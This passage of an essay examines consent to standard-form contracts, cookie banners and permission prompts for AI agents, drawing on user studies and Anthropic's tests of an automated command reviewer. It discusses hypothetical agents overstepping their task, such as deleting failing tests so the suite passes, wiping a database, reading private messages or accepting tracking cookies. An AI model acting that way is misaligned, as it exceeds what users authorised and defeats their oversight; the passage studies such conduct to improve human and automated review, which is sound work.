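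If one customer in a thousand reads and leaves, the company in the example profits from any clause that saves it more than about two cents per customer. The study is strong evidence against the informed-minority argument, at least for software, because it recorded what people did instead of asking them. It doesn't cover other ways terms can come to light, such as a journalist writing about an outrageous clause. Hillman and Rachlinski think incentives from reputation are likely to be fleeting online. They also point out that websites can identify the shoppers who compare terms and offer them better ones, in which case those shoppers no longer protect anyone else. They want courts to stop presuming blanket assent when companies do this.

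The failure of the argument doesn't refute blanket assent, which never depended on anyone reading the terms. But it leaves judges and legislators to keep those terms reasonable, and judges see only the terms that somebody takes to court.

### Agreeing to the deal and agreeing to the form

In her 2013 book *Boilerplate*, the law professor Margaret Jane Radin argues that mass-market forms strip people of important rights without real consent. Feldman (2014), in *Mutual Assent, Normative Degradation, and Mass Market Standard Form Contracts*, summarises her contrast between two worlds. In World A, two parties bargain and both freely agree. In World B, consumers enter contracts without knowing it or without being able to do anything about it, and Radin calls these "purported contracts".

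Michelle Boardman, reviewing Radin's book, defended general assent as a description of what shoppers actually do. She argued that they know the fine print is there, expect to gain from some of it, and agree on the understanding that it isn't very different from what they imagine. Radin replied in *Of Priors and Disconnects* that she knew of no research showing that people generally have this understanding, and that anyone relying on it would have to check market by market. Her objection challenges the idea of delegation, since a customer can hardly delegate the drafting of reasonable terms if she has given no thought to what they might be.

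Omri Ben-Shahar defends boilerplate partly because it keeps costs down. He offered the queue outside an Apple store on the day of an iPhone launch as evidence that nobody was taking advantage of the customers in it. In *Boilerplate and Consent*, the law professor Nancy Kim (2014) replies that the queue shows only that people love the phone. She says they buy it "without regard for its boilerplate", and that a rival phone wouldn't have come with better terms anyway. She also says there is no evidence that companies pass any savings from boilerplate on to their customers.

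Radin also doubts that a click shows agreement in the way the objective theory requires. The theory may have made sense, she suggests, among merchants who shared a language and business practices and could read one another's conduct. Companies today know that customers don't read the terms and wouldn't understand them. A reasonable company can then infer from a click that the customer wants the product, and perhaps that she expects some terms to apply, but not that she accepts any particular clause. Feldman answers that Radin is reviving a discredited theory on which private thoughts decide whether there is a contract. That seems unfair, because a click can be ambiguous as an outward act, whatever the customer is thinking. His other reply, that unconscionability protects consumers better than Radin allows, is more useful to the defence.

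The two sides differ less than they seem to. Llewellyn conceded that a signer doesn't assent to particular clauses, and Radin denies that she demands perfect knowledge. She thinks real contracts lie on a continuum and that some boilerplate is too far from genuine agreement to count, such as clauses that people never learn exist or that remove every practical means of redress. She would regulate these outside contract law. Barnes thinks the consent is perfectly good, but he makes a similar proposal in *Shifting Towards Boilerplate Regulation* (2024), urging legislatures to ban or restrict the worst terms.

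Kim would keep consent but demand more of it for some terms, which she sorts by function. "Shield" terms protect a company's own property, like a ban on smoking in hotel rooms, and need only notice. "Sword" terms take something from the customer, such as her right to sue, and "crook" terms slip in something that isn't obviously part of the bargain, such as a broad licence to use her personal information. Kim wants specific assent to sword and crook terms. She thinks the way a company presents information can affect whether people ignore it. After American regulators introduced star ratings for SUV rollover risk, the number of models with only one or two stars fell from thirty in 2001 to one in 2005, as buyers began to care.

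### The fortieth request

Blanket assent can explain what the developer agreed to at her coding agent's fortieth prompt if we treat the task as the deal. "Repair the failing tests" is then the dickered term, the type of transaction is a coding agent working on her project, and the individual commands are the details she left to the agent.

Her yes covers running the test suite and editing the code that the tests check. It doesn't cover a command that uploads her passwords to an unknown server or wipes a customer database, because nobody who asks for repaired tests would reasonably expect either. A command that deletes the failing tests is a subtler case. All the remaining tests would pass, and she might not notice for weeks, but the deletion would defeat the meaning of "repair", which Llewellyn's second condition rules out.

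Section 211(3) gives much the same result. Anyone who knew her instruction would have reason to believe that she would refuse to let the agent wipe the database if she realised what the command did. Installing an unfamiliar software package is a harder case, because many developers would expect it as part of the job, while others work for companies that forbid it. Hillman and Rachlinski would look at how the request was presented, what she was trying to achieve, and what is normal in the trade, and those facts could support either conclusion.

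A strict defender of the duty to read might object that the dialog showed the command in full and asked about nothing else, so the command wasn't fine print. On this view, each prompt is a separate deal with the command as its dickered term, and she specifically assented to whatever the command said. The objection is fair for a short command that she could have understood at a glance, but weaker when the command runs to several lines under a description such as "Clean up test data". In that case she probably agreed to the description, and a harmless label on a destructive command resembles the hidden clauses that courts treat as procedurally unconscionable.

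The excuse that reading isn't worth the trouble is also weaker for the developer than for a shopper, because she can refuse a command, while a shopper who reads a form still can't change it. At half a minute each, she could read 4,800 commands in a forty-hour week. If more than about one in 4,800 would set her back a week, and reading would let her catch it, she saves time by reading them all. She may still be right to skip some if the agent is reliable enough or works on a copy that she can restore.

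### Binding a bargain and authorising an act

Contract doctrines mostly settle who bears a loss, and courts apply them after the fact. A harsh arbitration clause has no effect until the computer breaks and the buyer wants to sue, and a judge can then strike it out. The man with the database could have returned his disk. Courts can usually repair the damage, so wrongly presuming that an unread yes covers any reasonable term does limited harm.

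An agent's command takes effect within seconds of the developer's yes. If it deletes the only copy of a database, a judge can later decide that this fell outside her reasonable expectations and award her money, but that won't restore the data. It makes more sense to presume that a general yes doesn't cover irreversible acts and to require specific assent for them, as Kim does for terms that take away a customer's rights. The developer would occasionally have to stop and consider a request before approving it. Specific assent matters even more under standing permissions such as "always allow", where she never sees the later commands.

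Barnes might reply that medicine, where the stakes are higher, has reached a conclusion similar to his about patients who sign without full knowledge. But a patient who skims a surgical form has normally agreed to the specific operation, and her surgeon couldn't justify removing a second organ by citing a clause she hadn't read. She missed only the details of a decision she did make. The developer likewise decided to have the tests repaired, but she made no such decision about the database.

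An agent may destroy things that other people have a stake in. It seems fair to hold someone to a form she signed unread because she is mainly risking her own money and rights. But when an employee approves an unread request to delete a database, the customers whose records it holds have agreed to nothing. Her yes might make her employer, rather than the company that makes the agent, pay for the damage without giving the agent any right to delete the customers' records.

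## The case for fewer and better requests

The developer could have understood most of her forty commands, and she could have refused any of them. Many designers and regulators therefore think people can judge requests, and they blame organisations for asking too often, interrupting at the wrong moment and describing requests in words that don't help people decide. They expect that someone who answered three clear questions a week would give meaningful answers, so they recommend fewer and better requests.

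People who hold this view can accept most of what Ploug and Holm say about habit. But they must also predict that if requests become rarer or clearer, people will think harder about the ones that remain. Researchers have tested this with cookie banners and, more recently, with AI agents.

### What the layout of a banner decides

In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) first studied the banners that websites already used. They collected 5,087 from popular European sites in August 2018, three months after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect, and closely examined a random 1,000. About 86% gave visitors no choice except, at most, a button to confirm. Some 57% steered people towards accepting, for example by highlighting the Accept button or ticking boxes in advance, and only 39% named a specific purpose for the data. Utz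 and colleagues concluded that the vast majority probably broke European privacy law. Since most of these banners offered no real choice, it is hard to blame visitors for dismissing them unread.

Between November 2018 and March 2019, researchers ran three experiments on a German-language shopping website that let them vary its consent banner. Each of the 82,890 visitors saw one version and learned of the study only after clicking or after 30 seconds had passed.

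In the position experiment, 14,135 visitors saw the same Accept and Decline buttons in one of six places on the screen. Of the visitors shown a box in the bottom left corner, 37.1% responded, compared with 9.6% for a bar along the bottom and 2.9% for a bar along the top. Utz and colleagues think the corner box got the most responses because it covered the text people had come to read. That suggests many visitors responded to get rid of it, and a small follow-up survey is consistent with this. Of 61 respondents who had clicked, 44 said the banner annoyed them and 13 said they had clicked out of habit.

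The next experiment, with about 36,500 visitors, varied the choices on offer. Some banners had a tick box for each category, such as analytics or marketing, and others had one for each company involved. Around 30% of visitors on phones and 10% on computers accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% when they were empty. Among people who submitted an answer to the category banner, excluding the few who chose only some categories, 83.6% accepted everything when the boxes were ticked and 0.16% when they were empty. Cookiebot, which supplies banners to other websites, gave the researchers its records of about three million decisions on 2,000 sites, where the figures were 98.8% and 5.6%.

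So the form of a request matters enormously, as the designers say. It is less clear that a better form reveals what people want. A visitor who leaves unticked boxes empty has taken the default, just like one who leaves pre-ticked boxes ticked. And when the site offered two plain buttons, Accept and Decline, more visitors accepted than declined. Utz and colleagues suggest that people who don't much mind cookies won't make the effort to switch them on, or that a list of what the site does with data puts people off. Only the second explanation would mean that the banner had made anyone think. Most visitors had little time to think anyway, since about 85% normally left the site within ten seconds.

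Changing the banner's wording had little effect. In the last experiment, 32,225 visitors saw a banner that referred either to cookies or to collecting "your data", with or without a link to the privacy policy. Slightly more people responded when the banner mentioned cookies, and the link made no significant difference. Kim's example of star ratings for SUVs worked much better, but those buyers were already making a decision they cared about, and they could compare cars. The survey found one mistake that better wording might correct. Of 94 people who said what they thought would happen if they clicked Decline, 28 expected the site to shut them out. A banner could include a short sentence explaining that visitors can read the page either way.

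### Europe's attempt to cut the number of banners

Even when banners are well designed, people still face a great many of them. In November 2025, according to Clubic's *EDRi*, an interview with a digital-rights campaigner, the European Commission presented its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data and technology. The cookie part would have let people choose once, in their browser for instance, whether websites may track them. Websites would have had to respect that choice, sparing people repeated requests for at least six months. An earlier browser setting, Do Not Track, was similar, but websites didn't have to obey it and mostly didn't.

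The EU's data-protection authorities, whose guidance already warned of click fatigue, supported the aim. According to Kosmo's *Datenschutz oder Profit*, an Austrian article on the reform, they wanted fewer consent windows and less decision fatigue, and they welcomed some limited new exceptions but had concerns about other parts of the package.

National governments rejected the browser setting in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that this position removes the central choice entirely and instead lengthens the list of purposes for which a website needs no consent. The additions include cookies that a site needs to provide a service, measure its audience or keep a device secure. Kosmo reports that under the Council's text, people must also be able to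 refuse with one click or something equally simple, and a website may not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months after a refusal.

Germany and France had opposed the browser setting, warning that it would harm the European economy, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* on the German site Netzpolitik. Germany still voted against the final text, along with Austria and Estonia. Among other complaints, it thought sites should have to wait only three months before asking again. The privacy group noyb blames lobbying by Google. PPC Land reports that Google had commissioned a study of what the setting would cost. Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies* reports that nineteen digital-rights groups had urged lawmakers in September to keep the Commission's plan, which they considered the only real simplification in the package.

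Newspaper publishers were relieved when it was dropped. The European Publishers Council says in *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal* (2026) that a central setting would have given browser makers more control over publishers' relationships with their readers. Publishers have advertising money at stake, but Utz's findings on tick boxes suggest that they have a point. If most people keep the default, whoever chooses the browser's initial setting decides most of the answers. A law could address this by requiring browsers to leave the setting blank until the user chooses, and to ask her when she isn't trying to read something else.

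None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree on its own position before it can negotiate with the governments (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (6 October 2026) described the camps in Parliament as still far apart, and Netzpolitik later reported that Parliament's position was due in February.

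The two plans reduce requests in different ways. Under the Commission's plan, a person would still decide whether websites may track her, but only once. Under the governments' plan, the exempt cases would not need her consent. That is arguably more honest than collecting a meaningless yes, and Corren, who wants regulators to save consent for what matters most, might approve if the exemptions are harmless. But she could no longer refuse anything on the exempt list, and Netzpolitik expects some tracking to become easier.

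The four-month rule will do less than it seems to, because it applies to each website separately. McDonald and Cranor roughly estimated how many sites an American visits in a year. Someone who visited that many in Europe could still see about four new banners a day, even if no site ever asked her twice.

### Plans and predictions

People who build AI agents face the same problem on a smaller scale, and they have tried several ways of asking for approval less often. One is to ask the user to approve a plan instead of each step. Before changing any code, the developer's agent might propose to correct a date calculation, update two tests that depend on it and run the whole suite. She can judge whether the plan does what she wants while she is already thinking about the task. Users seem to look harder at plans, since they reject 39% of them and only 3% of individual permission requests, by Anthropic's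 count.

A plan is also much closer to Llewellyn's dickered terms than a shell command is. But an agent often finds out what it needs only after it has started, such as when a test depends on a package nobody mentioned. If it has to ask her about every departure from the plan, the prompts return. Otherwise, somebody or something has to judge whether a departure is small enough to be covered by her original yes.

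Another approach is to predict what the user would say. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 Americans to imagine training a personal assistant to know when it could share their data with tools such as a travel booking service or a banking app. For each request, people could choose to share always, share but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share. They chose "always" most often for entertainment (55.6% of the time) and least often for finance (22.2%).

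Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict these choices. They gave a language model each person's earlier decisions, along with facts such as the person's age and how much they care about privacy. They also gave it suggestions from collaborative filtering, a technique shops use to recommend products, which assumes that people who made similar choices in the past will keep doing so. The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

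People had granted 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test, so a system that always said yes would have been right 69% of the time. With no record of a person's earlier decisions, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, which is slightly worse. It wrongly predicted both yeses and noes. It predicted a yes for 15.2% of the requests that people had refused, so it would have handed over data against someone's wishes about 350 times. Wu and colleagues can reduce the errors by letting the system answer only when it is most confident. It is then right 94.4% of the time, but it answers only about a quarter of the requests and leaves the rest to the user.

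The test also left out the hardest cases. It counted only "always" and "never" answers, because those express a standing preference that a machine could learn. But when the assistant asked for data it needed, people gave one of those answers less than half the time. Otherwise they wanted to be asked again, and even an accurate prediction can't satisfy that wish.

A predictor also learns from bad decisions. In Wu's study, nearly everyone shared some data the task didn't require, and people who mistakenly believed the assistant needed a piece of data shared it 78% of the time. If the developer had trained such a system on her forty prompts, it would have learned that she approves everything.

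### A model as reviewer

The remaining approach is to have a machine reviewer, such as Claude Code's auto mode, do the checking and involve the user only when something looks wrong. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would extend auto mode to new sessions in most Claude apps on individual and team plans.

Anthropic offers some evidence from real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from customers who had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The harm scale ran from 0, for something like overwriting a scratch file, through 7, for damage such as deleting rows from a live database, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Harm rated 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions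 where people approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode.

Anthropic sells the tool, so its figures should be read with some care. Users choose their own mode, and a developer working on a live database may well prefer to approve actions herself. Her sessions would then contain more serious accidents even if she were the better reviewer. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were or whether its systems flag the two kinds of session equally often. If they flagged manual sessions only when something had gone badly wrong, that alone would make the manual figure look worse. The company's experiment with a planted dangerous command is better evidence about who catches more, because it compared people and the model on the same commands.

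### Eighteen actions and three ways of asking

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three designs directly. In early August 2026, Yan recruited Americans who did not work in software, and 113 remained after exclusions. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions, as it sorted their inbox, got them to the airport and tidied their travel plans.

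The day's goals required eleven of the assistant's proposed actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the task: phoning the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, and reading the user's bank transactions and private messages. The prompts described every action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved.

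One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For another group, a language model had screened the actions in advance. It let eight go ahead and passed ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. The last group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five required actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

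| Design in Yan's experiment | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach prompts approved | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| Model screens first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| User writes rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of it than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with machine screening, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

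The rules people wrote explain much of this. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask me first", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically". "Ask me first" only postpones the decision, and people mostly said yes when asked, so it is less cautious than it looks. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, the user approved 133 at the time and only 15 ran automatically. Private information is the clearest example. Both of the day's attempts to read it were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without blocking anything legitimate. But 23 of the 35 people chose "ask me first", and the assistant read the private data in 36 of 70 attempts.

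Some of the high approval rate comes from selection, since people who chose "never" had no prompts to refuse for that kind of action. But the share of overreach blocked includes everything that "never" stopped, and it was still the lowest of the three. Yan's data can't show why people who had written rules approved so readily. Perhaps setting up a rule made them feel they had already been careful.

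The group with machine screening is the best test of the case for fewer requests. It saw fewer and better-chosen prompts, with seven out of ten concerning overreach, compared with seven out of eighteen for people who saw everything. The instructions also said that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. If fewer and better requests make people more careful, this group should have refused more overreach, but it refused slightly less. People in this group did spend longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds against 8, though overreach may take longer to judge than an obvious calendar entry.

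This was one small experiment with a scripted day, and nobody's money or messages were at stake. The session took about eleven minutes, so it can't reproduce the weariness of a developer who has answered prompts for months. Going from 18 prompts to 10 is a modest reduction, and someone whose prompts fell from four hundred to four might behave differently. Assignment was random at first, but Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules. Those recruits don't seem to have created the gap with approving everything, because it was 25 points in the original sample, which had only 16 people in that group. The three designs also differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which feature caused the worse results.

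Users may also want some of the actions that count as overreach. When asked, 30 of the 34 people in the group that approved everything let the assistant phone the airport, and most of them probably thought it was a good idea. A traveller who reads a clear offer of insurance for $12 and accepts it has fully consented, even if she never asked for insurance. Yan's percentages therefore measure how well people held the assistant to its task, which is only indirect evidence about the quality of their consent.

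Before the day began, people said what they would want in eight similar situations. Members of the group that wrote rules were later prompted 56 times to allow something they had said the assistant should never do, and they approved it 24 times. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have clicked Allow without recalling what they had said ten minutes before. People in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control, so they could not have used that feeling to tell which was happening.

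### Answers on someone's behalf

Each way of asking less lets something other than the person give some of the answers, and those answers may not be hers. Suppose a system like Wu's correctly predicts that the developer would let a travel site have her date of birth, and sends it. If consent requires an outward act, she hasn't consented, because she did nothing. Similarly, a neighbour who borrows a ladder without asking doesn't have permission, even if the neighbour is rightly sure that the owner would agree. On Keiser's simplified mental view, a person consents to whatever she doesn't oppose, so an accurate prediction identifies consent that already exists. But nobody can tell in advance which predictions are accurate, and Keiser's warning about acting without good evidence of someone's will applies to all of them.

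The case that the system's approvals carry the developer's consent is stronger if she switched it on herself. People often delegate decisions, and someone who lets her accountant sign a tax return is bound by the signature. The developer is then consenting to the arrangement, and that consent needs to meet the usual conditions. She should know roughly how often the system gets it wrong and which matters it covers, and she should be able to overrule it. Wu and colleagues envisage users keeping control over whether to accept the system's decisions, although a user who reviewed them all would have as many to consider as before.

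A browsing agent that meets a cookie banner is a harder case. Suppose a developer asks an agent to find a cheap flight to Lisbon, and it clicks Accept All on six airline sites to clear the banners. The airlines now hold six records that look exactly like a visitor's consent. The GDPR requires consent to be a clear affirmative act that is informed and specific to a purpose, and the developer never thought about tracking. People who click Accept out of habit have at least agreed themselves, but here the yes came from software the developer had asked to do something else. Her request might imply agreement to whatever the search needed, but where Decline opens the same page, the search didn't need her to accept tracking.

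If she had told the agent to refuse tracking wherever it could, the clicks would carry out a decision she had made. The Commission's browser setting would have done the same for everyone who chose to refuse. A general yes is more doubtful as consent, because she would be agreeing to tracking by companies she has never heard of, for purposes she hasn't seen.

When a developer asks a coding agent to repair the tests, she consents to that work, and a machine reviewer checks whether each command falls within her request. It can take over the checking that she was doing badly by the fortieth prompt, and may do it better. But it can't authorize anything she hasn't. If it approves a command that deletes the customers' records, neither she nor the customers have agreed to the deletion, however many dangerous commands it has stopped before.

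## How attention changes as requests accumulate

A developer approved her fortieth command before she had finished reading it. Her attention may have declined a little with each prompt, dropped mostly after the first two or three, or been low from the start. The remedy depends on which of these happened. If her attention declined over the afternoon, a break or a cap on prompts should restore it. If she brought the habit from years of clicking through cookie banners, she is as likely to skim the first prompt of the day as the last.

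### Getting used to a warning

People respond less to something they see again and again, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues write in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) that people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it and unconsciously compare later warnings with it. If a later warning matches, they pay it less attention. Unlike a tired person, who responds less to everything, a habituated person takes notice again when something new appears.

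Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with each later viewing. This doesn't prove that anyone had become careless, since recognising a familiar picture takes less work than making sense of a new one.

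To see what happens over a longer period, Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people and tracked their eye movements at the same time of day on five consecutive days. Each day the participants looked at 260 images for three seconds each and rated how serious the warnings among them were. Some warnings always looked the same, while others changed between viewings, with a new background colour, an added symbol, or an animation that made them jiggle or grow. The researchers also included new images each day to tell habituation from tiredness.

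Attention fell within each day and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined across the week. People's eyes stopped at about nine points per viewing on the first day and just over seven by the fifth. They got used to the changing warnings more slowly.

Viewing 260 images in a scanner is very different from using a phone, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. They built an app store and asked students to download, try and rank three unfamiliar apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested. Four possible permissions were risky: charging the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling browsing data. The researchers told the students to refuse any app that requested one of these, tested them on these four permissions, and warned that they might lose course credit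 if they reviewed too many dangerous apps.

The 102 students who completed at least half of the days saw 7,248 permission warnings, or about five each per weekday, and 2,695 of those contained a risky permission. At the start, they refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55%, while students whose warnings kept changing refused 76%.

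The students still cared about the permissions. When the researchers asked them afterwards how much each one concerned them, the risky permissions averaged 6.03 on a scale of 1 to 7, and the harmless ones 1.97. Many of the late approvals therefore went against the students' own stated views, which counts against treating a habitual yes as a sign of what a person wants.

Habituation is probably only part of the explanation. Students who refused an app had to find another one, and those who installed a risky app saw nothing bad happen, so some may have concluded that the warnings were false alarms. Students whose warnings changed in appearance had the same reasons to stop refusing, and their refusals fell by 11 points, compared with 32 for students whose warnings looked the same each time. The 21-point difference is the best estimate of how much the unchanging appearance reduced refusals.

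In the study's statistical model, the odds of refusing a risky app fell by about 3% with each warning a student saw. Odds of eight to one at the start (a refusal rate of 89%) would fall to about 1.2 to one (54%) after 71 warnings, or roughly three weeks' worth, which is very close to the rate in the group with fixed warnings. But the model assumes that every warning has the same effect, so it couldn't have detected a sudden drop. Separately, the odds of refusing were about twice as high when a risky warning came after a day or more without warnings, although this estimate only just reached statistical significance.

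People can therefore look less closely from the second viewing onwards and, for weeks, still refuse most of what they should. The students could do this because they knew exactly which four items to look for. Someone without such a list depends more on reading each request.

Repeated requests can reduce attention more when they come faster. Vance and colleagues describe two online experiments by Cristian Bravo-Lillo and others, who showed people the same dialog repeatedly and then changed its contents. In the first, only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the second, people who saw the dialog more often were about a third as likely to notice immediately. A coding agent that asks for permission every minute is more like these experiments than like the app store.

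### Habits from other dialogs

Habituation to one warning can't explain why someone carelessly answers a dialog they have never seen. The explanation has to be a habit carried over from other dialogs. Ploug and Holm's example of the pregnant woman and her blood tests involves this kind of habit.

In the classic experiment, reported in *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent request. The versions differed in three features of the dialog. Some asked politely or had button labels that made clear the decision was voluntary. Others looked more like an end-user licence agreement, the long legal text that people must accept before installing software.

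Böhme and Köpsell found that users accepted a consent dialog more readily the more closely it resembled a licence agreement. The polite and voluntary versions got fewer yeses, although one would expect from social psychology that politeness would increase agreement. To separate considered answers from quick ones, the researchers recorded how long people took to answer and whether they opened the online help. They concluded that politeness probably has a small positive effect, but that quick, unthinking responses outweighed it. In their view, years of licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one.

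The experiment shows clearly that a dialog's appearance changes how users answer. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers didn't control how many licence agreements each user had accepted, and they say only that these "presumably" caused the habit. Users may instead have believed that they had to click Agree to continue, as they usually do when installing software. Clicking Agree for that reason is a judgement, though a mistaken one. The voluntary wording would have corrected the mistake, which would also explain why it reduced acceptance.

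Vance and colleagues summarise an experiment by Joshua Sunshine and others in which people remembered their answers to earlier security warnings and repeated them for new ones, even when the level of risk had changed. In a study by Kat Krol and others, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those who ignored it said afterwards that they did so because they saw warnings every day.

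If habits carry over like this, the developer brought them from other dialogs to her coding agent's first prompt of the morning. She had already answered several dialogs that day and thousands in the years before. A break from the agent would not undo much of that.

### Missing what is rare

Most commands that a coding agent proposes are harmless, and this makes people more likely to miss the harmful ones. Under the low-prevalence effect, people who search for something rare miss it more often when it does appear. This effect is separate from habituation, which depends on how often a person sees a request.

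In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to decide whether pictures of jumbled, overlapping objects, similar to airport baggage scans, contained a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people had learned that the answer was nearly always no and gave up looking sooner.

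In some of these misses, people notice the target, but only after pressing the button. When Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff repeated the experiment in 2007 but let people correct their previous answer, people caught many of their own mistakes. Computer users, too, sometimes click Yes and then see what the dialog said. They can switch off a location permission a moment later, but a command they approved may already have deleted a folder.

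The remedies that work against habituation would not remove this effect. If 999 out of 1,000 commands are fine, the user still learns that the answer is yes, even if the prompt changes colour every time. Showing fewer prompts would help only if a larger share of them deserved a no. Even that may not be enough. In Yan's experiment, people whose prompts a model had screened refused slightly less overreach than people who saw every action. Perhaps the effect matters mainly when bad requests are very rare, which they weren't in either group.

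### One dangerous command

In 2026, while deciding whether to replace agents' permission prompts with an automated check, Anthropic tested how much attention developers pay to the prompts. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Each tester worked with a coding agent in a test environment and approved or refused its requests. Partway through the session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

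Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a detection rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two points in either direction. Testers who saw the command early in their session refused it about 17% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. Anthropic also ran the same commands through the automated check in auto mode, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions.

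The fall in refusals from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, and it removes more than two-thirds of the refusals, but it accounts for little of the overall failure. If a design had kept all the testers as alert as they were at the start of a session, about 83 out of 100 dangerous commands would still have got through, compared with the 86 that did. Even among testers who had already seen more than 50 prompts, most of the misses would have happened without any loss of alertness.

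The early testers had little time to get used to this agent's prompts, so something else must mostly explain their answers. They may have brought habits from other tools, and people who test software for a living have seen many dialogs. They also had no reason to expect a dangerous command, and each of them saw exactly one. The decline is less certain than the overall rate. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the early and late groups, or whether the command's timing was randomized. If it wasn't, the late group may have contained more people who had reached 50 prompts quickly by clicking through them.

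The setting probably made people less careful. The testers were being paid to finish a task and were not working on their own code, and they may reasonably have thought that a destructive command couldn't do much harm in a throwaway environment. On the other hand, people often behave better when they know they are being evaluated. The net effect is hard to guess, but I would not be surprised if developers working on their own projects refused noticeably more than 13.6%.

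 Developers with real work at stake have more to lose from a careless yes.

The comparison with the automated check also has limits. Anthropic designed the check to block commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, so it should catch clearly dangerous commands. A detection rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer that refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check or the testers refused in this experiment.

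Still, the testers added little to what the check caught. They refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A habitual yes seemed acceptable in the case of the vegetarian and the lentils if she would have stopped at a request she wanted to refuse. This experiment comes close to testing that condition, and about six in seven people did not stop, at least in this setting.

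### Why Yan's participants did so much better

In Yan's simulated day, people who had to approve every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. They still allowed 94.1% of the required actions. The students in the app store did even better at first.

| Experiment | Share of requests that called for a no | What people knew | Refused |
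|---|---|---|---|
| Vance and colleagues, fixed warnings | 37% | Exactly which four permissions to refuse | 87% at the start, 55% after three weeks |
| Yan, approving every action | 39% | The goals of the day | 59.6% |
| Anthropic, planted command | One request per session | That they were taking part in a coding study | 13.6% |

Yan's short sessions explain little of the gap between Yan's result and Anthropic's. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, but Anthropic's testers refused just 17% even early in their sessions.

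Rarity probably explains more of the gap. Yan's participants soon came across something questionable, while Anthropic's testers could answer dozens of prompts without seeing anything wrong. But in Wolfe's experiment, reducing the share of pictures containing the target from one in two to one in a hundred raised misses by 23 points, and the gap here is more than 40 points even counting only Anthropic's early testers. Searching a picture and judging a command are different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that rarity was not the only cause.

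The wording differed too. Yan's prompts were in plain language, and "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" is hard to misread, while only someone who reads a shell command and knows the syntax can tell whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's testers were professionals who could presumably have understood the commands, so wording matters here mostly because a command takes longer to read than a sentence.

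The people in the two experiments also had different tasks. Yan's participants only had to allow or refuse requests, after answering eight questions about what an assistant should be allowed to do. The prompts interrupted Anthropic's testers while they had coding to finish. This difference seems at least as important as rarity, and it makes Anthropic's experiment the better model of the developer's afternoon.

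The two rates also measure different things. Some of the overreach in Yan's study was mild, such as the phone call to the airport, and participants refused about 68% of the rest. Approval ranged from 88.2% for the phone call to 20.6% for announcing publicly that the user was travelling. The closest action to a destructive command was deleting the timesheet, which 22 of the 34 participants (65%) refused, so accounting for severity doesn't explain the gap and if anything widens it. Neither rate measures how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work, but together they suggest that this depends heavily on what else people are doing and what they expect to find.

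### Where people still look

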